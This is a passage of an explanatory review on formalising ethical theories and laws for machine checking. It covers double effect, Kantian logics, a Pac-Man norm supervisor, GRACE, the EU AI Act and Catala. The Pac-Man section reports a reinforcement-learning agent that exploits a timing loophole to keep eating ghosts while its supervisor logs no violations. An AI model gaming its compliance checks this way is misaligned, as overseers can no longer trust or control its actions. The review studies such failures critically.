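**AI judges** compare a formula directly with the text. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) notes that Lean can check exactly whether a statement compiles, but assessing its meaning still takes judges and human reviewers. In tests on 303 problems, *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) found that a language model used as a judge catches obvious inventions but misses subtle changes to the premises. The missing "only" is one such change. Judges also reject correct work. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the judge that looked for missing content rejected nearly half of the correct items among the everyday inferences.

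**Expert review** found the errors in the GDPR study that four AI reviewers had missed, including the leak of health data to the employer. Experts can recognise when a valid, well-formed rule is legally wrong, but they are slow and expensive, and few lawyers can read formal logic. Amazon's system splits the source document into numbered statements and shows which rules are based on each one, so a reviewer can look for statements without a rule. This would not reveal the missing rule in version 1, because the clause on complaints has other rules.

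These methods have different weaknesses, so it is worth using several. For the complaints clause, a few test cases written by someone who knows the code would probably help more than any amount of back-translation. None of the methods addresses false facts in a running system, which depend on where the data comes from.

### Cheap proofs and expensive statements

Writing proofs used to take most of the effort in formal verification. Verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected that developers would be able to verify much more software as proofs took less work to write. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing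 bugs.

As proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of the work and the risk lies in stating the right property, which has to be exact. For example, Anthropic's proofs about one library for RISC-V chips show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. They don't cover larger inputs or programs with several threads.

Software is easier to specify than norms because nearly everybody agrees that a program should not make memory errors, and developers can reuse much the same property for many libraries. Norms rarely offer a property that is so widely accepted and reusable. Each clause of a telecommunications code needs its own formula, and a formula for closing complaints can't be reused for the next clause. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, people had to write only the one-line goal. By contrast, the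 experts' formalisation of three subsections of the Australian telecommunications code has 52 rules, and somebody has to check each of them against the text.

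## Machine-ethics prototypes and what they showed

Researchers in machine ethics try to build machines that can follow moral principles. They have mostly avoided the translation problem by writing the principle and the facts of each case as formulas by hand. Their prototypes are therefore poor evidence about translation, but they show what happens when somebody states a moral theory precisely enough for a machine to apply it.

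The 2005 Athena prototype by Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello encoded the philosopher John Horty's deontic logic of what agents ought to do given their choices. One choice dominates another if its outcome is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and sometimes better. An agent ought to see to it that p if all its undominated choices guarantee p. If two cyclists, Jade and Kai, are riding towards each other, keeping left is better for Jade only if Kai also keeps left. Neither of her choices dominates the other, so without a traffic code she has no duty to keep to a particular side.

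Somebody has to supply the choices and norms as premises. No robot acted on the one proof that the researchers worked through.

### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is an old principle about actions with both good and bad effects. Roughly, an agent may cause harm as a side effect of doing enough good, but may not aim at the harm or use it as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalised the doctrine in the deontic cognitive event calculus, which has operators for obligation, knowledge and intention. In their version, an action complies if it meets five conditions:

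1. The action is not forbidden.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a threshold γ.
3. The agent intends at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good effect.
5. The agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the action.

"On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect" (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) automates the first four of the doctrine's five conditions. The fifth, which it leaves for later work, requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, and this is much harder to compute. Without the fifth condition, the check can't distinguish an agent that causes harm reluctantly from one that is glad of an excuse to cause it.

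They tested the check on two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In the first, the agent can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can push that person in front of the trolley, which stops it and kills him. The inputs were formulas about positions, movement and deaths (39 for the first problem and 38 for the second), a value of −1 for each death, a threshold of 0.5, and the premise that the agent ought to save the two people. From this duty and the agent's belief that it has the duty, the prover derived that the agent intends to save them.

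| Step | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate what happens without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulate what happens with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Check whether the harm is a means | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | complies | does not comply |

The checks on prohibition and intention took another 0.57 seconds for the two problems combined. The verdicts match the usual philosophical ones, and they differ from each other only because of the fourth condition.

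That condition depends on how "means" is defined. The prover tests whether one effect is a means to another by removing every formula that mentions the things involved in the first effect and checking whether the second still occurs. If nobody had been standing on the other track, switching would still have saved the two people, so the death of the person there is a side effect. Without the man to push, nothing would have stopped the trolley, so his death counts as a means.

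The definition removes the person, though, not only the harm to him. A dentist's drilling hurts a patient and cures the patient's toothache. Without the patient there would be no cure, so the pain counts as a means and the treatment fails the check. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their definition becomes unintuitive when both effects involve the same object. The printed formula also seems to reverse which formulas to keep and which to remove. The simulations gave the intended verdicts, so the program presumably removes the right ones.

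The second condition adds up the value of the effects at every moment until some horizon. If prevented deaths count in the action's favour, switching scores +1 per moment because it saves two lives and loses one. With a distant enough horizon, even a small lasting advantage would exceed the threshold. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that a longer horizon makes the doctrine stronger. A longer horizon does strengthen the conditions on means and intentions, which then cover more effects, but it can make the condition on benefits easier to meet.

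The first condition has the extra negation described earlier, so as printed it accepts a provably forbidden action. The same formula also appears under the label "Prohibitions" in the list of information that a system must expose. A developer who followed the text closely would make the mistake in both places.

The requirement that the agent intends no harm is met if a bad intention cannot be proved. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one. Its action should fail the check, but it will only if the premises include that intention.

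The check therefore requires access to a system's intentions, and the paper describes complete black boxes as impossible to verify. Asking the system what it intends would mean relying on its honesty. Neither trolley problem tested the part of the check that concerns intentions, because the agent in both had only good intentions. No acting system used the check either, although the paper sketches how to attach it to a planner.

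### Gewirth's argument for rights

Benzmüller and colleagues include a more ambitious theory among their case studies. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anybody who acts at all must accept a certain moral principle. In outline:

1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I can't pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
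3. I must therefore claim a right to them.
4. My only ground for this claim is that I act for purposes, so I must grant the same right to everybody who does.

Gewirth's conclusion, the Principle of Generic Consistency, is that agents must respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own.

David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller published an Isabelle/HOL formalisation of the proof in 2018. The formalisation required an extended higher-order deontic logic that can also handle broken duties, and Benzmüller and colleagues present it as evidence that their method scales to difficult ethical theories. Its inputs are premises and definitions, and its output is a proof about agents in general, but it did not govern any particular agent.

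Critics have long disputed the third step, since needing something doesn't obviously give anyone a right to it. Isabelle can't settle this dispute, but it accepts the step only once someone states the premise behind it, so critics can see exactly which claim to challenge.

### Kant's universal law in Isabelle

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles, which he called maxims, that they could also will everybody to follow. Suppose somebody short of cash falsely promises to repay a loan. If everybody in need of money did this, lenders would stop believing such promises, and nobody could get money by making them. On a reading that the philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends, a maxim is wrong if it would defeat its own purpose in this way once everybody adopted it.

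Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, added this test to the Isabelle version of the Carmo and Jones logic, in about 100 lines. A maxim consists of circumstances C, an act A and a goal G. The main definitions are:

- A person **wills** the maxim if, whenever C holds, that person does A.
- The maxim is **effective** if G comes about exactly when the person wills it.
- It is **not universalisable** if it is ineffective in every world where everybody wills it.
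- If a well-formed maxim is not universalisable, it is prohibited.

The last line is an axiom. Singh found that it leads to contradictions for maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". Requiring maxims to be well formed is meant to exclude these by ruling out circumstances that already contain the act or the goal.

With suitable assumptions, Isabelle proved three verdicts. Lying is prohibited, because its goal requires somebody to believe the lie, and people stop believing a statement if everybody lies about it. Joking is permissible, because its goal doesn't require belief. Lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding is also permissible. Singh also wrote eight tests of whether a formalisation fits Kantian ethics, for example that obligations never contradict each other and that the system can prohibit violence. The new system passed all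 eight, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the plain deontic logic passed none.

However, the printed definitions prohibit every well-formed maxim. They count a maxim as well formed for a person if "if C then G" and "if C then the person does A" are both false in every world. The rest follows in a few steps:

1. An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So in every world the circumstances hold, the goal is not reached, and the person doesn't do A.
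2. The person therefore doesn't will the maxim in any world.
3. So there is no world where everybody wills it, and it is trivially true that the maxim is ineffective in all such worlds.
4. The maxim is not universalisable, and the axiom prohibits it.

By this reasoning, "when somebody is drowning, I will throw a lifebelt so that they survive" is prohibited if it is well formed. The definition should presumably require only that the circumstances occur without the goal in *some* world and without the act in some world.

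None of the eight tests could reveal the mistake, because none requires the system to permit anything. The proof about jokes should have revealed it, but that proof cites neither the axiom nor the assumption about trust. It uses only the form of the maxim, the fact that the maxim is well formed, and the definition of a joke. If no world reaches the goal, it is trivially true that whenever the goal is reached, somebody believes the falsehood. On the most obvious encoding, then, a well-formed maxim can't be a joke, so the assumptions contradict each other and Isabelle could prove just as easily that joking is prohibited.

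The proof about the murderer looks similar. It relies only on the murderer's own maxim being well formed and on his being at the door in every world. A verdict on somebody else's lie should not follow from those two assumptions. Singh comments that the other assumptions are too weak to generate a prohibition, but failing to derive a prohibition does not prove permission.

Singh used Nitpick to find a model of the axiom, which shows that the axiom is consistent. Searching for a model of the assumptions about jokes would have tested whether they are consistent too. Singh counts Isabelle's ability to list the facts used in a proof among its advantages, and here that list reveals the problem.

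Even a corrected version would depend on how somebody describes the action. Singh discusses the example of someone who adopts the maxim of lying for money only if their name is John Doe. This maxim passes Kant's test because hardly anybody else has that name. For a military drone, a person or another program would have to decide whether to include the hospital next to the weapons factory in the maxim. Singh says the system is not yet ready for deployment.

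### Olson's logic of universal law

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, builds a new logic for the same principle. A maxim now has an action and a purpose, but no circumstances. The agent, called Karli, wills that everybody with her purpose acts as she does, and also wills her own maxim. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible. Otherwise it is permissible. Olson wrote out the proofs for three cases by hand, each with its own background facts:

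| Karli's maxim | Facts that the proof needs |
|---|---|
| Make a false promise to get money for travel | Somebody else wants travel money. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it. People believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. |
| Murder a rival to get a job and keep it | Murder secures the job only if nobody murders Karli. Somebody else wants to be hired over her. |
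| Never help others, to have time for leisure | Everybody wants leisure. Nobody can stay alive without help from others. |

The logic classifies all three maxims as impermissible. None of the facts is a moral rule, so the logic derives moral verdicts from non-moral premises, as Olson intended. It can also distinguish a murderer's use of a knife from a surgeon's, because their purposes differ.

The verdicts are only as good as the facts supplied, however. If nobody writes down that false promises destroy trust, no contradiction follows and Karli may lie. The premise about trust is also too strong. Some people do make false promises, so this premise implies that nobody believes any promise. Even an honest promise to repay then can't bring in money, and it is forbidden under the logic. Olson notes that promising survives occasional abuse and plans to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few".

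A more basic problem arises when the background facts include that Karli has no travel money yet. In the proofs, anyone who wills something also wills whatever it implies, given those facts. In classical logic, anything implies a true statement, so Karli wills that she has no money. But her maxim also implies that she has the money, because a maxim's action has to cause its purpose. She therefore wills a contradiction, and would even if she planned to earn the money by working. The surgeon's maxim fails in the same way when the facts include that the patient is still in danger. Attaching times to the statements would remove the conflict, since Karli could lack the money today and have it next month.

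The logic would also be awkward to use as a guardrail. Permission requires confirming that a contradiction doesn't follow, and no program can always do this because the logic includes first-order logic. Olson assumes that somebody has already formulated the maxim, and no agent used the logic to act.

### A theorem prover that supervises Pac-Man

Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a theorem prover to control what agents do, though only in simple computer games. Through reinforcement learning, the agents learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Before each move, a "normative supervisor" turns the state of the game into facts, adds the rules, and calls SPINdle, a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic. SPINdle labels each statement in the rules and facts as provable or not provable (*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable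 Normative Compliance*, 2022). The supervisor then removes the forbidden moves, and the agent picks the best remaining move. If every move breaks a rule, the supervisor allows only those that break the fewest.

In the main experiments, the agent plays the arcade game Pac-Man. It collects food in a maze and can win extra points by eating ghosts after swallowing a power pellet. The basic "vegan" rule forbids it to eat ghosts. Each row of the table covers 1,000 games.

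| Maze and rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, no supervisor | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Large maze, eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Large maze, also avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Small maze, no supervisor | 68.5% | 442 | 0.85 |
| Small maze, eat no ghosts | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |

In the large maze, the supervisor prevented nearly all violations without affecting how often the agent won. The remaining violations happened when Pac-Man had no permissible move, usually because it was trapped between two ghosts. SPINdle ran on an ordinary laptop, rarely with more than 50 rules, and took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at most. Finding the least bad move took about 46 milliseconds.

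The supervisor checks only the next move, which explains the poor results in the other supervised games. The agent has learned a plan that ignores the rules, and the supervisor only blocks individual steps of it. When power pellets were off limits, Pac-Man sometimes stood still next to one because its plan kept selecting the forbidden direction. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car that plans a route along a private road and detects the ban only when it gets there.

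Keeping the supervisor on during training helped, but the agent also learned to exploit a loophole. In the small maze, it now won 80.5% of its games but still ate 0.138 ghosts per game, and the supervisor recorded no violations. If Pac-Man and a ghost enter the power pellet's cell in the same step, the game makes the ghost edible and Pac-Man eats it at once. The supervisor checked the move before the ghost became edible, so no rule applied. After Neufeld added a rule against entering that cell, the agent ate no ghosts and still won 81.2% of its games.

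Another game tested how an agent behaves when it cannot avoid breaking a duty. A merchant has to cross a forest with goods to sell. It must stay out of dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it there, it must negotiate by handing over its goods. The first dangerous area is unavoidable. Under the supervisor, the merchant entered it, gave up its goods when attacked, and later chose a safe route around the second area. Neufeld also worked out by hand what would happen if the same rules were written in temporal logic, which developers often use to keep learning agents safe. The rule "never be in danger" would keep the merchant at home. Dropping that rule and keeping only the duty to negotiate would let it walk through both dangerous areas. The comparison is good evidence that a logic of obligation can be worth the added effort in systems that act, not only in philosophical puzzles.

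Choosing the least bad move by counting broken rules is cruder, because a trivial rule counts as much as a vital one and writing a rule twice doubles its weight. Neufeld uses this doubling deliberately, adding a second rule against eating blue ghosts so that Pac-Man puts sparing them ahead of sparing orange ones. This is convenient with five rules, but in a long rulebook a duty's weight could depend on how many clauses someone happened to write for it.

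### GRACE and the therapy assistant

Pac-Man's supervisor knows what "move north" will do. For an agent built on a language model, it is much harder to tell whether a given action counts as, say, protecting a patient's privacy. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose an architecture that treats this as a separate problem. It has three parts:

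- The **moral module** uses explicit rules to derive which types of action are permissible, such as "report the risk of self-harm".
- The **decision-making module** contains the original agent, which chooses a concrete action, such as calling a certain number.
- The **guard** checks whether the concrete action belongs to a permissible type, and blocks it if not.

The rules in the moral module link reasons to types of action, and some rules outrank others. A "moral advisor", either a human or a committee, corrects the rules case by case by naming the type of action the agent should have chosen and the reason for it. The module then adds or revises a rule.

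Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an AI therapist that starts with two rules, to protect sensitive data and to follow the patient's express wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The only rule that applies protects data about the patient's location, so the therapist tells nobody. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the moral module adds this as a rule that outranks privacy. The system therefore gets its most important rule only after it has failed a patient. Developers could reduce the danger by writing the obvious rules in advance, but the architecture exists because they can't anticipate every rule the system will need.

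Next, a patient announces the same plan and asks the therapist not to intervene. The new rule requires a report, the rule about wishes forbids one, and nobody has ranked the two. The moral module therefore permits both reporting and not reporting, and the decision-making module chooses between them. That module is a neural network, and the moral module was added because such networks are opaque, yet the network makes the most serious decision in the example. A cautious version would refer unranked conflicts to a person.

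If the agent decides to report the risk, the guard checks that the number the agent is about to call is an emergency number. That check is simple, but Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that matching actions to types can raise difficult philosophical questions, and that in some settings the guard's check will be probabilistic at best. In those settings, the proof would be only as reliable as the guard's estimate.

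The paper reports no measurements. It refers to two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. It leaves to future work a full evaluation of how much performance the agent loses, how reliably it follows the rules, and how well the system takes advice from real overseers.

### Toy cases as tests of theories

One objection to all this work is that the cases are tiny and hand-built. The researchers chose the theory, the facts and the examples, and they usually knew which answer they wanted. Results from two trolley problems and an arcade game are little evidence that a prover could supervise an agent in a hospital.

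Defenders can reply that most of these prototypes test theories rather than deployments. Benzmüller and colleagues describe experimentation as trying out a new logic or ethical theory to see what would follow from adopting it. A small case is enough for this, just as one counterexample is enough to refute a mathematical conjecture.

The reply holds for experiments that could have gone wrong. Neufeld's agent exposed a gap in the rules that their author had not anticipated. Singh learned by using Isabelle that Kant's principle needs a restriction on maxims. By contrast, Olson supplied just the facts that each proof needed to reach the expected verdict, so the proofs show that the logic can express the argument but hardly test it.

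The reply also doesn't excuse errors in the theories themselves. The extra negation in the doctrine of double effect, the definition that prohibits every well-formed maxim, and the rule that makes Karli will her own poverty have nothing to do with the size of the examples. No proof assistant would flag any of them, because they are mistakes about what the formulas mean. They are easy to find here only because each theory fits on a page or two, and similar mistakes would be much harder to spot in a theory with thousands of definitions.

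Two easy checks would catch many of them. Researchers could use a model finder to confirm that each example's assumptions can all be true together. They could also test whether each theory permits plainly harmless actions, such as throwing a lifebelt or earning money for a trip.

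## Formalised law and compliance systems

Unlike the researchers behind these prototypes, lawmakers do not write rules to suit a logic. A statute's definitions and exceptions appear in different places, and later amendments change both. France introduced family benefits in the early 1930s and has regularly amended the conditions since. According to *Catala* (2021), a paper on a programming language for legislation, the amount now depends on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and further regulations. These provisions take into account the children's ages and incomes, the household's income and location, and who has custody.

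Law is a harder test than ethics, but also a better documented one. A court decides who owns a disputed fox and a benefits office pays each family a definite amount, whereas no authority settles what to do about a runaway trolley. A formalisation of law can therefore be wrong by a standard that its authors did not choose.

### Article 5 of the AI Act

Lawniczak formalised parts of the EU's AI Act in Isabelle/HOL. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* shows some of the formulas next to the text that came into force in August 2024.

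Article 5 bans certain AI practices. Point (a) covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. In symbols, the formalisation reads

∀x. subliminal(x) ∧ consequence(x, harm) ∧ purpose(x, distort behaviour) → O prohibited(x).

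To test it, Lawniczak described a system that uses a subliminal technique, causes physical harm and is meant to distort behaviour. Sledgehammer proved that the system ought to be prohibited. When the fact about the system's purpose was left out, Nitpick found a countermodel with a single world.

Isabelle answered both questions correctly, but the formula is narrower than the law. Its predicates follow a draft of the act from 2021, and the final version changed several conditions:

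| Final act | Formalisation |
|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Subliminal techniques only |
| Distorting behaviour as the objective or the effect | Distorting behaviour as the purpose |
| Significant harm | Physical or psychological harm |
| Social scoring by anyone, under point (c) | Social scoring by or for public authorities |

Suppose a chatbot deceives confused customers into signing away their savings. The act may well ban this, but the ban can't be derived from the formula. The old proofs also remain valid after the act is amended, so Isabelle gives no warning that they are out of date.

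The formula's conclusion, "O prohibited(x)", is also odd because it means that the system ought to be prohibited, which sounds like a duty for lawmakers. A guardrail checking whether a company may use the system would find no proof of a ban until somebody added a rule against using prohibited systems.

### An exception written as two rules

Article 5 also bans the police from using live biometric identification, such as face recognition, in public spaces unless this is strictly necessary for certain objectives. Standard deontic logic has no defeasible rules, so Lawniczak split the provision in two:

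- If the system's purpose is targeted search, detection or prevention, and it is not strictly necessary for that purpose, it ought to be prohibited.
- If it has one of these purposes and is strictly necessary for it, then it is not the case that it ought to be prohibited, and it ought to count as high-risk.

Isabelle gave the expected answers for a system with one purpose, targeted search, but the rules give wrong results in other cases. If the police use face recognition to list everybody at a demonstration, neither rule applies and no ban follows, although the act bans this use precisely because its purpose is none of the three permitted ones. If a system is strictly necessary for a targeted search but the police also use it for prevention, for which it is not strictly necessary, both rules apply. It then follows both that the system ought to be prohibited and that it is not the case that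 it ought to be, which is a contradiction in any of the logics.

Lawniczak ran a consistency check, and Nitpick found a model. However, the check covers only axioms, and the file introduces the rules as abbreviations, so the check would have succeeded whatever the rules were. Nitpick's model describes the relation between worlds but none of the predicates from the act. A useful check would have to include the rules, along with facts about systems that have several purposes.

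### A duty that the act does not contain

Lawniczak also tested a contrary-to-duty obligation from Article 16 of the draft. The formalisation has three norms and a fact:

1. High-risk AI systems must comply with the act's requirements.
2. If a high-risk system does not comply, its provider must inform the national authorities.
3. If it does comply, the provider must not inform them.
4. A certain high-risk system does not comply.

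This has the same structure as the data-protection example, and standard deontic logic fails in the same way. Sledgehammer derived a contradiction and then a duty to kill everyone, which Lawniczak had included as a test. In the Carmo and Jones logic, Sledgehammer proved the duty to inform the authorities, and Nitpick found countermodels to the opposite duty and to the duty to kill everyone.

The second result is less reassuring than it looks. Lawniczak wrote the second norm as "if the system does not comply, then it is obligatory to inform", with an unconditional obligation after "then", and did not use the logic's own operator for conditional obligation. The following argument then goes through:

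1. The system does not comply, so the provider ought to inform the authorities.
2. The system ought to comply, and it ought to be that if it complies, the provider does not inform them. The logic combines duties that can be fulfilled together, so the provider also ought not to inform them.
3. As in van Fraassen's paradox, these two conflicting duties together yield a duty to kill everyone.

The argument assumes only that the system could comply without anybody informing the authorities, and that it could kill everyone without anybody informing them. Nitpick can find countermodels because the file does not require worlds where these things happen to exist. Informing the authorities and not informing them are both obligatory even in the two-world model that Nitpick produced to show consistency.

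Both logics run into problems because of the third norm, which is not in the act. Lawniczak inferred it from the text to complete the usual pattern of contrary-to-duty puzzles. In a footnote on a similar example, *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* acknowledges that "need not" might be a better reading than "must not". If the provider of a compliant system is merely not required to inform the authorities, the contradiction disappears, even in standard deontic logic. Whether the formalisation works therefore depends on how someone interprets what the act leaves unstated.

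### What the provers could answer

Many duties in the act fall on particular parties, such as providers or importers. After the temporal STIT logic failed, Lawniczak made two extensions of the Carmo and Jones logic. One has a separate obligation operator for each kind of agent. The other has a single operator that takes any agent as an argument, which is more flexible but much harder for Nitpick to handle.

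| Provision | Logic | Provers | Model finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5, point (a) | Standard; Carmo and Jones | Proved the ban | Refuted it when a fact was missing |
| Article 5, biometric identification | Standard | Proved the ban for an unnecessary search | Refuted it for a necessary one |
| Draft Article 16, informing authorities | Standard | Proved a contradiction | Found no model |
| The same | Carmo and Jones, also with separate operators | Proved the duty to inform | Found a model and refuted the opposite duty |
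| The same | Carmo and Jones, agent as argument | Proved the duty to inform | Ran out of time on both questions |
| Draft Article 32, approving assessment bodies | Both extensions | Proved all five expected conclusions | Found a model |

Draft Article 32 was the largest test, with five paragraphs and four kinds of agents. But each of the five conclusions follows from one rule and the facts that trigger it, so the provers had little to search for. The experiments did not cover the act's rules about time, belief or matters of degree. For instance, the final act requires providers to correct a system if they "consider or have reason to consider" that it breaks the rules, while the formalisation makes this duty depend on whether the system actually breaks them.

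### The fox and the parrot

Courts often have to choose between competing values when a rule does not settle the case. *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY*, by Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld, encodes a theory of how they choose, developed by Lomfeld, a lawyer and legal philosopher. The theory has four basic values: freedom, security, utility and equality. Pairs of these values form legal principles. For example, "stability" combines security with utility, and "will" combines freedom with utility.

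A legal rule then states which principle outweighs which in a given kind of case. Like system E, the encoding uses a betterness relation between worlds. If s < t means that t is better than s, then principle B outweighs principle A when

∀s. A s → ∃t. (B t ∧ s < t).

In words, for every world where A is respected, there is a better one where B is respected. A verdict is recommended in this logic if the court reaches it in every better world.

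The main test was *Pierson v. Post*, an American case from 1805. Post was hunting a fox with hounds on public land when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court found for Pierson. The formal argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The fox was roaming free and was nobody's pet, so this is a dispute about a wild animal.
2. In such disputes, one party's stability outweighs the other party's will.
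3. Post pursued the fox, so he intended to have it, and a ruling for him would promote his will. Pierson caught it, so he possessed it, and a ruling for him would promote his stability.
4. The court has to find for one of them, so it should find for Pierson.

Sledgehammer found a proof automatically, but people supplied every premise, including the facts, the classification of animals, the links between facts and values, and the decisive ranking in the second step, which is essentially what the majority of the court decided. The proof shows that the verdict follows from the court's reason, but not that the reason was correct.

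The same tools can prove that Post should win. In that version, a fox being pursued by a professional hunter no longer counts as roaming free, and a new hunting rule ranks efficiency and will together above stability. This reflects the dissenting judge's view that hunters benefit the public by getting rid of foxes. The proof took about 20 seconds.

A shortcut in the encoding distorts this second argument. Lomfeld's theory has eight principles, some of which combine the same two values and differ only in which comes first. The encoding ignores this order, so stability and efficiency become the same set of values, as the authors acknowledge in a footnote. The new rule therefore ranks Post's will or stability above Pierson's stability, rather than weighing public benefit against legal certainty.

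In another case, *Conti v. ASPCA*, a parrot belonging to an animal welfare organisation escaped, and Conti caught it. The court returned the parrot to the organisation. Isabelle proved this verdict from a further ranking for domestic animals, under which an owner's reliance and responsibility outweigh the finder's stability.

Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld developed their definition of "promotes a value" by repeatedly testing and correcting it on these wild-animal cases, so the system's agreement with the courts is no evidence that it could predict a new judgment. The system is useful because it shows exactly where the two sides disagree, which is on whether a hunted fox is roaming free and on which principle should prevail.

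### Catala and the structure of statutes

Catala is a programming language for rules that determine amounts and eligibility, as in tax and benefit law. *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022) uses Section 121 of the US tax code as an example. This section exempts the profit from selling a home if the seller owned it and lived there for at least two of the previous five years. The next paragraph limits the exempt amount, and further exceptions follow. *CUTECat* (2024) notes that this structure, a base case with exceptions scattered through the text, is hard to express in ordinary programming languages.

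Catala handles it with a form of default logic, in which a general rule applies unless an exception does. Suppose a shop refunds the full price of faulty items. As exceptions, it refunds half the price after a year and nothing if the customer damaged the item. Catala would compute the refund like this:

| Item | Exceptions that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, one month old | none | full price |
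| Faulty, 14 months old | age | half price |
| Faulty, 14 months old, damaged by the customer | age and damage | the program stops with an error |
| Not faulty, one month old | none | no value, because the general rule doesn't apply either |

To resolve the error, the programmer must decide which exception prevails and label it as an exception to the other. Catala's developers first tried a more general system that compared priorities as the program ran. They abandoned it because it was hard to explain and to prove things about, and because every American and French statute they examined had a fixed tree of exceptions. With a fixed tree, nobody has to choose between methods for applying priorities, such as those that disagreed about the priest, the bishop and the cardinal. Catala has no operator for obligation, so it can compute what a family should receive but can't reason about what an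 office owes the family after breaking a rule.

The programmer writes each piece of code next to the article it implements. Amendments are easier to handle because anyone who changes an article can see which code depends on it. The program for French family benefits is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. Once compiled, it calculates a household's benefit in half a millisecond.

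Formalising the core of Section 121, about 15% of the section, took four two-hour sessions in which programmers worked side by side with tax lawyers. At that pace the whole section would take a little over 50 hours, although the developers expect the rest to be easier. In French agencies, by contrast, lawyers usually write a detailed specification and programmers implement it, often without looking at the law. *Catala* reports from interviews at one agency that programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers because the specifications are ambiguous or incomplete.

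### What the proof about Catala covers

A compiler translates Catala programs into a conventional programming language in several steps. The developers used the proof assistant F\* to verify the step they considered most delicate, which turns the rules for exceptions into ordinary code. They proved that if a Catala expression has a certain value, its translation has the corresponding value. The proof took one person-month and about 3,500 lines. While writing it, they discovered that the theorem they had planned to prove was false, so they proved a weaker one.

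However, the compiler doesn't run the verified code. The proof leaves out some features of the language, and the developers wanted better error messages than the verified version could give. So they rewrote this step, which takes up about 100 of the compiler's roughly 13,000 lines, and compared the two versions by eye. Nobody proved the other steps correct, and the proof doesn't cover whether a program matches the statute.

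Catala relies on lawyers to read the code and check that it matches the law. In a small, informal study, 18 French law students with no programming experience read the code for the first paragraph of Section 121 after a short introduction. The developers had planted a bug by reversing a "less than or equal" sign. After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code does exactly what the law requires, but only two of them had spotted the bug. The developers find this very encouraging for such a short course, and the students didn't know American tax law. But five students were willing to certify code with a reversed comparison, an error that can deny a benefit to everyone entitled to it.

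Programs can catch some errors that readers miss. *CUTECat* applies concolic execution, which runs a program on an example, works out which conditions the example met, and uses a solver to find examples that take a different path through the program. A tester can use this to look for a household to which two conflicting exceptions apply. Solvers still need help with realistic statutes, which often involve lists of children or properties. *DueList* (2026) presents a method for such lists and tests it on French rules about child custody, housing benefits and inheritance, which had to be translated from Catala by hand.

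### Systems in daily use

Governments have calculated taxes and benefits by computer for decades, mostly without proofs. French housing benefits go to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about 18 billion euros a year, according to a presentation by Merigoux (2022). The government publishes 80 pages of rules for calculating them, with six methods, four formulas and many special cases. In 2022, the family benefits agency calculated them with an older system called CRISTAL, not with Catala.

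The French tax office writes its income tax rules in its own language, M. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* presents Mlang, a new compiler for M. The paper derives the precise meaning of M from the tax office's existing system and reports tests of Mlang on the office's private test cases. The office then began moving its production system to Mlang. This is stronger evidence of practical use than any of the proof-assistant projects has, but it comes from testing rather than proof. MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler*, the project's public code repository, states that the compiler's output has no legal guarantee of correctness. The developers closed the repository to further changes in January 2026.

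Success on the test cases means that Mlang's results match the tax office's. If the office had misread the law, Mlang would reproduce the mistake.

Compliance checkers based on defeasible deontic logic do more than calculate amounts. They derive which obligations and prohibitions are in force and compare them with what a company or an agent does. The Pac-Man supervisor shows that such a checker can be fast enough to run alongside an agent. There is much less evidence about how accurate these checkers are. The study of the Australian telecommunications code compared machine-written rules with expert ones, but it didn't measure how often a checker using either set would judge a real company correctly. The Pac-Man results, which count the ghosts eaten, don't measure this either.

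To measure how often a compliance checker agrees with a regulator, somebody would have to collect the regulator's past decisions, have people who don't know the outcomes enter the facts, and compare the checker's results with the decisions. They should count the companies it wrongly flags separately from the violations it misses, because a company and a regulator will care about different errors.

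### Rules that need judgment

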